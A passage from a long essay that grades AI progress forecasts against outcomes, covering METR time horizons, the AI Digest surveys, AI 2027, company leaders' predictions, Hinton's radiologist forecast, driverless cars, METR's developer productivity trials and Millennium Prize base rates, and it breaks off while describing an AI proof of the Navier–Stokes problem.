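The most serious doubt is about what the tasks represent. They are self-contained and a computer can check the answers. Companies can train models most easily on this kind of work. METR's November update included tasks without a checkable answer, and the results were worse. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tried on real tasks from Epoch AI met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

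Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap using data that OpenAI and Google released on their employees' use of AI. At 80% success, the horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI (after an adjustment) and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart for the same models were 33 and 41 times as long.

The gap is probably real, but its size depends on the 80% threshold. Naam discusses the objection that some of the tasks may be impossible. If 15% of the tasks that employees assign can't be done, a model has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and if 20% can't be done, it has to succeed at all the others. A forecaster could predict METR's number correctly and still be badly wrong about the effect on offices, or the other way around.

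### When the trend is a poor guide

Extrapolating from benchmark scores works best in the middle of the range. Scores near the bottom, such as those of the smaller versions of GPT-3 on MMLU, contain almost no information, and a model near the top can improve a great deal while its score barely moves.

New methods can also break a trend, as Minerva's did on the MATH benchmark. One of those methods, writing out reasoning step by step, still makes a large difference. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models that had to answer without it. GPT-5.5 succeeded half the time on questions that take people about three minutes, and this time horizon had doubled only about once a year since 2019. The questions differ from METR's tasks, so the gap between this horizon and METR's isn't due to reasoning alone.

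A method that speeds up progress may later stop doing so. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* estimated that time horizons were growing tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It attributed the faster pace to companies rapidly increasing spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. It expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once this spending took up a large share of computing budgets and could no longer grow faster than the total. There was no sign of a slowdown by November, when the doubling time was 3.6 months, which is still tenfold a year.

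AI may now be speeding up its own development, in which case forecasts based on past trends would underestimate progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI's work on research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outside forecasters can't check how long the faster pace is likely to last.

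Progress in robotics sped up sharply in 2026. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks the share of tasks on five benchmarks that the best robot-control system completes at least 80% of the time. That share rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, and then to 43% in the next three months, after general-purpose language models overtook systems built for robots. Someone extrapolating the previous year's trend in August would have predicted 27% for November. If the three-month trend continued, the share would reach 100% by the autumn of 2027.

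## Scorecards of forecasts made one or two years ahead

Most forecasters adjust trends for what they expect companies to do next, and after a year or two anyone can check whether the adjustment helped. Several forecasters have graded such predictions, often their own. One group predicted benchmark scores much better than the contestants of 2021 and 2022 did.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, ran its survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. It recruited 421 people through X, its mailing list and its contacts, so they already followed AI. According to Epoch AI, 73% had some professional or academic experience in the field, but four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, 17 years before the date in Grace's 2023 survey. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead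 to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

Five questions asked what the best score on a benchmark would be by the end of 2025. The benchmarks were RE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified, Cybench, OSWorld and FrontierMath. On RE-Bench, a system scores 0 if it doesn't improve the code it starts with and 1 if it matches an expert's solution. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real programming problems, and Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking contests. OSWorld consists of simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document.

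| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

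The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. The largest benchmark error was on Cybench, where some respondents thought companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores. AI Digest had also told respondents that the best score so far was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The forecast implied that 38% of the tasks would remain unsolved, but only 18% did. By that measure, it was off by a factor of two, about as much as the revenue forecast.

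The FrontierMath result was partly luck. Three weeks after the survey opened, OpenAI announced o3, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, and the best reported score rose from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast made before the announcement was about 30 percentage points too low, and o3's score already exceeded it. The median forecast made afterwards was about 10 points too high. Two-thirds of the respondents answered after the announcement, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, and the two groups' combined forecast was 40%.

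Late respondents generally gave higher forecasts on the other benchmarks too. This helped them on Cybench and OSWorld, where the overall median was too low, and probably hurt them on SWE-bench Verified. Timing also mattered for leaderboard rank. Kokotajlo came 41st out of 413, but 8th among the 138 people who answered before o3's results were available. Of the 40 people who beat him, 33 could see those results before answering.

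Some of the outcomes are inexact. The RE-Bench score came from running Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and nobody had evaluated two other leading models that might have done better. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the final score comes from a somewhat different test than the one people forecast. The 24% for o3 was OpenAI's own figure, but Epoch AI, the source of the final outcome, measured closer to 19%. That difference may explain part of the late respondents' overestimate.

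About a third of the respondents also gave 80% intervals. On the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of these intervals included the outcome, close to the ideal 80%. On revenue, only 58% did. As a group, the respondents were about as uncertain about benchmarks as they should have been, and far too sure about revenue. This doesn't show that each person was well calibrated, because everyone's interval for a question is checked against the same outcome.

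### Why revenue was harder

*How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) gives the revenue figures that respondents saw, and OpenAI's dated from August 2024. By December, the companies' combined annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by 12) was about $6.4 billion, not the $4.7 billion respondents saw. The median forecast implied growth by a factor of 3.4. Applying that to the correct starting figure gives about $22 billion, so the old figure accounts for about two-fifths of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth, since many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year and it grew 4.8-fold.

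Cotra, who came third in the survey, made the same mistake, predicting $17 billion. She wrote in Planned Obsolescence that she first blamed a misreading, because she had thought the question was about total revenue for 2025. She then realised that the misreading made no difference, because she had simply multiplied the starting figure by a growth rate. She also overestimated nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, so her errors were the opposite of the usual complaint that people expect too little of AI on tests and too much of it in business.

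Benchmark scores were easier to predict partly because respondents had more recent data on them. Developers also work to raise their scores on popular tests, which makes rapid gains a safer prediction. Most scores can't exceed 100%, so a forecast of 88% can be at most 12 points too low, while revenue has no such limit.

The forecast for public concern was wrong in the opposite direction. Gallup asks Americans every month to name the country's most important problem, and the forecasters expected the share mentioning computers or technology to quadruple. Epoch AI suspects many of them just picked a small round number. Those who said 5% or more tended to expect job losses and safety worries to get much more attention than they did.

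### The year 2026 so far

The 2026 edition of the survey closed on 25 January, but its questions run to the end of December, so there are no final results yet. Cotra published interim grades for her own 2026 predictions in August, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). She had listed five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year, and five harder ones that she thought it had about a 20% chance of doing.

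By mid-August, AI had clearly done two of the likely tasks. It had finished a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old would and solved the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. Cotra also thought it had, in spirit, done one of the unlikely tasks, writing a paper good enough for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal. AI systems had settled more than a dozen open questions, but people objected that the systems couldn't explain their work well enough to write the paper. Organising a wedding for 100 guests was still far off. She wasn't sure about organising a child's birthday party, and two AI models that helped her with the grading gave different answers on whether AI had already done it without anyone reporting it.

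She concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Her probabilities may not have been too low, though, since they imply that AI would do five of the ten tasks by the end of December, which is compatible with two or three by August. She also acknowledged that she chose tasks that are easy to specify, which tend to be easiest for AI.

Her revenue forecast looks low again, even though she raised it substantially. She expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $110 billion in December 2026. Todd reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached a combined $100 billion by July.

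### AI 2027 and the pace of progress

Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published *AI 2027* in April 2025, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over programming early in 2027, then speeds up AI research, and reaches superintelligence within the year. Because the scenario gives dates for nearly everything, they can compare its pace with that of real events.

Lifland and Kokotajlo published the first grading in February 2026. The most obvious shortfall was on SWE-bench Verified, where the scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score was 74.5%, a gain about a fifth as large as predicted. The leading company's valuation reached $500 billion about four months late. The boost that AI gives to AI research was also behind, mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of how large it was when the scenario began. Revenue was slightly ahead,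 with OpenAI at about $20 billion a year compared with $18 billion in the scenario.

Lifland and Kokotajlo's overall figure of 65% depends on how they combined these results. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Averaging all 15 gives a pace of 75%, and the median is 84%. They instead averaged by category, so that computing power wouldn't dominate, and got between 58% and 66%. That is sensible, because they are least sure how capable a given amount of computing makes a model. But someone who preferred weighting every prediction equally could honestly report that the scenario was nearly on schedule.

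The time horizon result is even more ambiguous. METR's 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical fast run of the model behind the scenario, and this comparison is the better test of the forecasters' reasoning. A better test of what readers were told is the graph published with the scenario, which contained an error. The horizon grew at 0.66 times the pace shown in that graph.

They also graded the story's descriptions of events and found most of them accurate. As the story predicted, AI agents became useful to programmers but remained unreliable for ordinary errands. However, the story put its leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, when the real lead among American companies was at most two months.

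Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) published the next grading in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and estimated a pace of 70% to 90%. Part of the increase may be because they dropped the older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores that had been far behind. Their largest error was about how many Americans would name AI as a top concern, the same question that AI Digest's respondents got wrong. They now wonder whether they chose a poor measure. They had also written that by mid-2026 the Chinese government would have merged the country's AI projects and made computing power a priority, but they saw no sign of this.

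If progress stays at 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*, AI would take over programming in mid-2027, a few months later than in the story. The story followed a path its authors considered likely, but their median forecasts were later because delays are easier to imagine than much faster progress. Lifland, one of the main authors, had a median of 2030 for a similar milestone, so progress could be slower than in *AI 2027* and still be faster than he expected.

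### Todd's comparison over 18 months

In October 2026, Todd compared forecasts by superforecasters, the public, AI experts, company leaders and himself with what had happened since early 2025. In a March 2025 article, he had argued that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, and critics said he had fallen for the companies' hype. He now thinks he was too cautious. He counts about three of the article's informal predictions as on track and three or four as too slow.

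He began making formal forecasts in August 2025, when he joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. The table compares four of his forecasts with other panellists' forecasts for the end of 2026. The panel's time horizon question dates only from April 2026, so the forecasts for it looked about eight months ahead.

| Question | Others' median | Todd | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | mostly lower than Todd's | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
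| Hard programming problems | 14% (experts) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | about 3 hours | 6 hours | over 3 hours by May 2026 |
| AI company revenue | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $225 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The revenue forecasts aren't quite comparable, because the superforecasters' figure covers only OpenAI and Anthropic, while Todd's covers the leading AI companies as a group. His revenue forecast is the only one in the table that might turn out too high. Todd also answered a fifth question, about how much work AI would assist with, and the result fell within his interval.

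Two groups forecast scores on FrontierMath, which allows a rare comparison. AI Digest's respondents expected 40% by the end of 2025. Todd expected 32% by the end of 2026, and he was more optimistic than most of the panel, although the panel had half a year's more evidence. The panel had far more senior people, so expertise can't explain the difference. AI Digest's respondents had probably followed recent models more closely. They were also selected for expecting rapid progress, which made their forecasts look good in a year when progress was rapid.

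Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI had improved faster since 2024 than before, and he couldn't tell in early 2025 whether this would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated early benchmark gains. His worst forecast was a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem or something similar by the end of 2027. Those two reasons don't fully explain it, because he had also assumed that finding new ideas would be much harder for AI than solving difficult problems with known answers.

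His headline claim that almost everyone underestimated recent progress applies to capabilities and revenue. But most forecasters expected little effect on economic output or employment by now, and he agrees that they were right.

Grading long-range forecasts early also makes the record look more one-sided than it is, as it did with Grace's 2022 survey. A forecast for 2030 is proved too low as soon as a score passes it, but it can't be proved too high until 2030. The gaps on mathematics and programming are too large for early grading to explain fully.

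### Company leaders and their deadlines

Todd found that company leaders were the main group to overestimate progress, and only slightly. When they forecast something in six months, he suggests assuming six to 18. Yet websites that track bold predictions show leaders missing repeatedly. In AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), heads of AI companies made three of the four failed forecasts, and the fourth was Hinton's prediction about radiologists. The one successful forecast came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning about AI, who bet that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad by 2025.

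Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it within a year. Seven months later, several articles reported that it had happened at Anthropic. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025) read the prediction generously, as applying only to Anthropic, and still concluded that it was probably false.

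Musk said in April 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any one person around the end of 2025. In August 2026 he said that it would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus (2026) complains in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that this is the old prediction with a new date. Marcus is hardly neutral, and offered to bet Musk a million dollars both times, but the dates are on record. In the 28 months between the two forecasts, the predicted event moved only four months closer, from 20 months away to 16.

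Sam Altman's miss is more debatable. He predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and AI Forecast Ledger counts this as wrong. *AI 2027* similarly predicted that AI systems in 2025 would work more like employees, but Lifland and Kokotajlo graded that prediction as fairly accurate, citing Anthropic's coding agent, which was earning more than $500 million a year by September. The graders seem to have disagreed mostly about what it means to join a workforce.

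These records are compatible with Todd's conclusion because he measures how far off a forecast was, while the ledgers record only whether the deadline was met. Suppose a company head says AI will do something in six months, an academic says five years, and it happens after 15 months. The company head was nine months too early, and the academic was 45 months too late. A ledger of bold claims records the company head's forecast as a miss and probably omits the academic's, because nobody considers "not for five years" a bold claim.

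The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) sorts predictions into "falsified" and "open" and has no category for those that came true, so it can't show how often anyone is right. Some lists do include predictions that underestimated AI progress. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Jessica Taylor marks as false her own 2023 prediction that AI would still fail at a certain kind of simple word puzzle in 2025. She says she underestimated how much models would improve.

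Todd's correction is generous to the leaders, though, because it lets a forecast take up to three times as long as stated. By that standard, Musk's April 2024 claim wouldn't fail until April 2029, and few claims about the past two years could have failed by now. The correction also works better for claims about specific tasks than for claims about superintelligence, which has no agreed test.

In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* notes that no other AI company seems to have an official predicted date. Its author was sceptical but tried to define what would count as success, which will make the prediction easier to grade than most.

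### "Situational Awareness" after two years

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series "Situational Awareness" in June 2024. He argued that human-level AI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible" and that the US government would end up running a project to build it. A mid-2026 scorecard covered eight of his main claims and listed three as on track: models outperforming college graduates at office work, steady growth in effective computing power, and enormous investment, which had grown faster than he predicted. It listed four as too early to settle, including human-level AI and the government project.

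The only claim the scorecard graded a failure was that open models would fade as American companies kept their methods secret. Chinese developers were releasing open models only three to six months behind the best private ones, and much more cheaply. Aschenbrenner was right if he meant only that the very best models would stay private, but the grader chose the broader reading because the essay's argument for guarding AI secrets depends on it. Readers who replied still disagreed about whether the claim was a clear miss.

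The result also depends on when the forecast is graded. In the spring of 2026, AI revenue seemed far behind the annual rate of about $100 billion that he had sketched. By July, on Todd's figures, the gap had closed or nearly closed, depending on which companies are counted. "On track" is also a weaker result than "correct". The claims rated "on track" are mostly about trends that were already visible in 2024, and the claims that made the essay famous are still unresolved.

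### Graders with a stake

Nearly all of these graders scored their own predictions or those of people they know. Lifland helped design AI Digest's survey, answered it, chose the scoring method and judged the outcomes. For that reason, he kept his own entry anonymous on the leaderboard, which removes the temptation to show off, but his grading could still be biased.

The decision on how to resolve a single question can change a score considerably. AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. The median forecasts were 60% for hacking, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The first two happened. In May 2025 AI Digest expected to leave the third unresolved because OpenAI had changed its rating system, but it counted it as having happened in the final results. Without the third question, the median forecasts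 have a Brier score of 0.14, which is good. Including it raises the score to 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time.

The annual State of AI Report counted as correct its prediction that a Chinese lab would overtake the American ones on a major leaderboard. Kimi K3 had come first on one site's web development ranking, though the report acknowledges that this wasn't an overall lead. It was stricter about its prediction that a film made largely with AI would win over audiences and cause a backlash. One such short film won a public vote, and the cinema chain AMC then declined to show it after complaints, but the report gave only partial credit because wide acclaim hadn't been established.

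The same few models set most of the records on AI Digest's five benchmarks, so the results aren't independent. Respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 did slightly better on the benchmarks than those who expected it sooner. This is some evidence that the respondents weren't simply enthusiasts who happened to be forecasting a year of fast progress, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

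## Predictions that came too early

Some founders of AI, like some company heads since, predicted milestones too early. In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who wrote some of the first AI programs, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40. In 1965 Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be largely solved within a generation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though he later disputed the quotation.

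### Always about 20 years away

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed 257 predictions that other researchers had collected from the literature since 1950. Ninety-five of these gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, using the midpoint of a range, the year by which the predictor gave a 50% chance, or the median answer from a group of experts. A few people had predicted only a weaker or stronger kind of AI, and he used their dates unchanged.

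The predicted dates often differed by 50 years, but 34 of the 95 predictions put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years away. This resembles Platt's law with a shorter delay, and the suggested motive is similar. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the idea that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. They rejected it because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

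Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding was a mistake. They reported that experts and non-experts made almost the same predictions, and concluded that expertise added nothing. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had misread a column in their spreadsheet, and they agreed. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority", not whether the person making it was an expert, so some people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, had been counted as both experts and non-experts.

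Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them. The share that put human-level AI 10 to 25 years away was 54% among researchers working specifically towards it, 47% among futurists, 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among everyone else. Half of the last group's predictions put it more than 75 years away. The groups seem to differ, though the samples are tiny. Optimists may also be more likely to choose a career in building human-level AI.

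By 2012, 15 of the 95 predictions had failed, and none had come true. But until human-level AI exists, a predicted date for it can only be proved too early. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) lists 23 failed predictions from 1950 to 2025, all but one of them too early. It has a similar problem because it includes only missed deadlines.

### Radiologists

In November 2016 Hinton told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was "completely obvious" that within five years deep learning (neural networks with many layers) would do better than radiologists. He then added, "It might be 10 years", according to The New Republic, but people who repeat the prediction often leave this out. The economist Gans, who was there, recalls that nobody on stage objected and that the argument seemed compelling.

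Gans separates Hinton's prediction that AI would take over reading scans from his advice to stop training people. The advice was clearly bad. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years, and that their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. In May 2026 there were 7,469 open job postings. AI Forecast Ledger instead cites workforce growth of 17.3% from 2014 to 2023, and AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* gives 12% from 2010 to 2025. By AuntMinnie's figures, the number of radiologists per person hardly changed, so the present shortage would be much worse if hospitals had taken Hinton's advice.

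Some of the ten-year retrospectives overstate the case against Hinton's prediction, though. In *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, Jones (2026) cites a shortage of about 600 imaging technologists in the San Francisco area. But technologists operate the scanners, and Hinton's prediction was about the doctors who interpret the images.

Hinton's prediction about reading scans is harder to grade. AI Forecast Ledger marks it as a miss because the number of radiologists grew, but his five-year forecast was about how well machines would read scans. As early as 2017, a model called CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. Mousa explains in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that such results meant less than they seemed to, because most models looked for one condition in one kind of scan and their accuracy could fall by up to 20 percentage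 points at a different hospital. One radiologist told her about a model that mistook surgical staples for bleeding.

Success in trials had misled people before. In the 1990s, software for spotting breast cancer on mammograms did well in controlled tests, and American regulators approved it in 1998. A later study of 43 clinics found that those using the software did 20% more biopsies but did not detect more cancer.

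In September 2026, two months before Hinton's ten years were up, researchers at Alibaba and several partner institutions published a much broader model in *Science*. Sina's *诺奖得主Hinton预言十年后 阿里通用医疗影像AI登Science正刊* (2026) reports that they tested the model, DAMO RADAR, on abdominal CT scans for 146 conditions in 18 organs. Its average accuracy was higher than that of 23 of the 26 radiologists in the comparison. For this one kind of scan, Hinton's "10 years" was about right, at least in a test. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports that Hinton now thinks he was too optimistic by about a factor of three. That would turn his five years into 15 and put the date around 2031.

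Even a model that read every scan perfectly might not have replaced radiologists. Mousa cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest on other work, such as supervising scans, teaching and advising other doctors. The public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, and many malpractice insurers refuse to cover diagnoses that software makes alone. Faster reading can also increase demand. After American hospitals replaced film with digital images, the number of scans per insured patient rose by 60% in eight years.

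One reader of Mousa's article objected that many radiologists now work from home and do little except read scans. If so, the rules on payment and approval may be protecting their jobs more than the variety of their work does, and changing those rules could have a large effect.

### Driverless cars

In September 2016 John Zimmer, a co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that self-driving cars would provide most Lyft rides within five years. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but neither prediction came true.

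Driverless taxis did arrive, but they were rare. In the last quarter of 2024, more than three years after Zimmer's deadline, they provided 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. That estimate covers only Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, and counts trips in cars that can drive themselves within a defined area without anyone ready to take over.

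The superforecaster, Dan Mayland, forecast 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030. Both figures match a doubling of the 2024 share every year. At that rate, the share would be about 1% at the end of 2026, ten years after Zimmer's prediction. The median expert on the institute's panel forecast 7.3% for 2027, which would require the share to roughly triple each year.

Mayland thinks the experts paid too little attention to physical and regulatory barriers. A company has to build the cars and get permission city by city, and a bad accident could set it back. Growth on his path is so fast that a one-year pause would halve every later figure. Zimmer and Musk were right that cars could learn to carry passengers without a driver, but they expected significant numbers of these cars too early.

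### Programmers who felt faster

The forecasts about radiologists and cars came from a few confident people, but a METR trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), collected forecasts from a much larger group before anyone knew the result. The researchers recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 tasks that needed doing, and the researchers randomly allowed or banned AI on each one. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

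The table shows what each forecast would mean for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| | Time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | 61 minutes |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 62 minutes |
| Programmers' forecast | 76 minutes |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | 119 minutes |

The experts knew the design of the trial and could earn money for accuracy. Earlier experiments with artificial tasks had found time savings of 21% and 56%, and the experts' forecasts were about halfway between, so they may have relied on those results. The programmers were good at predicting which tasks would take longest, but they were wrong about how AI would affect their speed, and using it for months hardly changed their minds.

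Becker and colleagues found several likely reasons for the slowdown. The programmers already knew their projects very well, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and often had to clean up the ones they accepted. Someone starting a small new project might well have saved time. The study had only 16 programmers, so its estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 2% slower to 39% slower.

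In February METR (2026) published results from a second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools. The ten programmers who returned took 18% less time when they could use AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks the real savings were larger, because some people refused to take part rather than work without AI, and 30% to 50% of the participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. If 18% is about right, the programmers' original forecast of 24% was only slightly too high for the tools that came out within the next year.

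Most other estimates rely on what people say about their own work. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, 349 technical workers typically said that AI made them three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. The median respondent thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. At that time, AI was slowing down participants in the first trial, though they were different people. METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey.

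### What tends to lag

In recent years, AI has usually beaten forecasts of its scores on well-defined tests, while physical tasks, regulated work and measured productivity have tended to lag behind them. Folding laundry is overdue by the dates in Grace's 2016 survey, and the Metaculus crowd's economic forecasts were slightly too high. A job requires many abilities, whereas a test usually isolates one, and it often also requires equipment, legal permission and someone to take the blame for mistakes. AI can't do the job until all of these are in place.

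A clear test doesn't guarantee that AI will beat the forecasts. The methods also have to be improving quickly. AI scored lower than forecast on SWE-bench Verified in 2025, and by 2023 it still hadn't beaten the best Angry Birds players. Chess is also a clear test, and Simon and Newell's prediction about it was 30 years too early.

Revenue is the main exception in business. In 2025, AI companies' sales grew much faster than forecasters expected. Sales can grow faster than productivity because people pay for tools they think are useful. The programmers in METR's first trial thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. The median respondent to METR's survey said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep their AI tools for a month, though METR considers this weak evidence.

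The pattern may also depend on who was forecasting. Hinton, Zimmer and Musk made bold claims in public, while many of the forecasts that proved too low came from panels and contests. Ordinary forecasts of AI's effect on output and employment, which Todd reviewed, have been about right so far. But the 88 experts in the METR trial gave their forecasts privately and were still far too optimistic, which is the best evidence that bold personalities aren't the whole explanation. However, that is only one trial, with an unusual group of programmers.

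People don't always underestimate AI, even though they often have on benchmarks. In the METR trial, someone who assumed they do would have raised the experts' forecast of a 38% time saving, which was already much too high. In 2016, the same person would have agreed with Hinton that people should stop training radiologists.

Old failures are also a poor reason to dismiss current predictions. Simon and Minsky were thinking of programs with hand-written rules, running on computers millions of times less powerful than today's. Their mistakes are evidence that brilliant people can be overconfident about their own field, but not much evidence about what systems that learn from data can do. More recent failures also go out of date quickly. Within a year of the first programmer trial, METR believed newer tools were probably saving programmers time. Mousa described radiology models that mostly looked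 for one condition each, and about a year later DAMO RADAR could look for 146. The rules on who must read a scan have changed much less, so delays caused by regulation are probably a better guide to the next few years than delays caused by weak software.

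## What a missed forecast should change: surprise and base rates

A forecaster who gave a 20% chance to something that then happened may not have made a mistake. Judging that requires knowing the forecaster's reasons as well as the number. The Millennium Prize Problems are a good case because hundreds of people gave probabilities in 2025, many of them explained their reasoning, and the answer came sooner than most of them expected.

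### One solution in 25 years

LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports forecasts from 277 of the panel's experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public, collected between 18 August and 15 September 2025. The median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the problems by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The other two groups gave similar answers. But the experts disagreed widely. For 2030, a quarter of them said 50% or more and another quarter said 10% or less.

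Many of those who gave low numbers pointed to the base rate. Mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems, the Poincaré conjecture, in the 25 years since the Clay Mathematics Institute announced the prizes. If solutions arrive at a constant rate r, the chance of at least one within t years is:

P(t) = 1 − e^(−rt)

With r = 1/25, or 0.04 a year, this gives about 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040. The first two nearly match the median expert's forecasts. But the base rate covers solutions by anyone, and AI had never solved one of these problems. So the median expert was already predicting that AI would soon solve them at about the rate all mathematicians had before.

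The prize rules complicate the comparison. Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems*, the institute considers a solution only after a qualifying outlet has published it, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians generally accept it. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster who also predicted the spread of driverless cars, told the Forecasting Research Institute that he took "solved" to mean that Clay had recognized the solution. To meet the 2027 deadline, someone would have had to publish a solution by the end of 2025, so he put the chance at 2%.

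| By the end of | Median expert | One solution in 25 years | Same rate, allowing two years for the rules | Mayland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 9% | 1% | 2% |
| 2030 | 20% | 19% | 12% | 40% |
| 2040 | 60% | 46% | 41% | 80% |

On this reading, the median expert's 10% forecast for 2027 was too high. Some panellists had probably not read the rules, or were forecasting the proof rather than Clay's recognition of it. Others cited the rules as a reason for their low forecasts for 2027 and 2030, so those forecasts aren't their estimates of the chance of a proof by those dates, which may have been much higher.

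### Two proofs in ten weeks

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had long wanted to know whether the equations allow a smoothly moving fluid to speed up without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proves that they do, for a fluid at rest that a smooth force sets in motion. The model ran as about 10,000 simultaneous agents, which found the proof about 88 hours after the first ones started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and check a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof.

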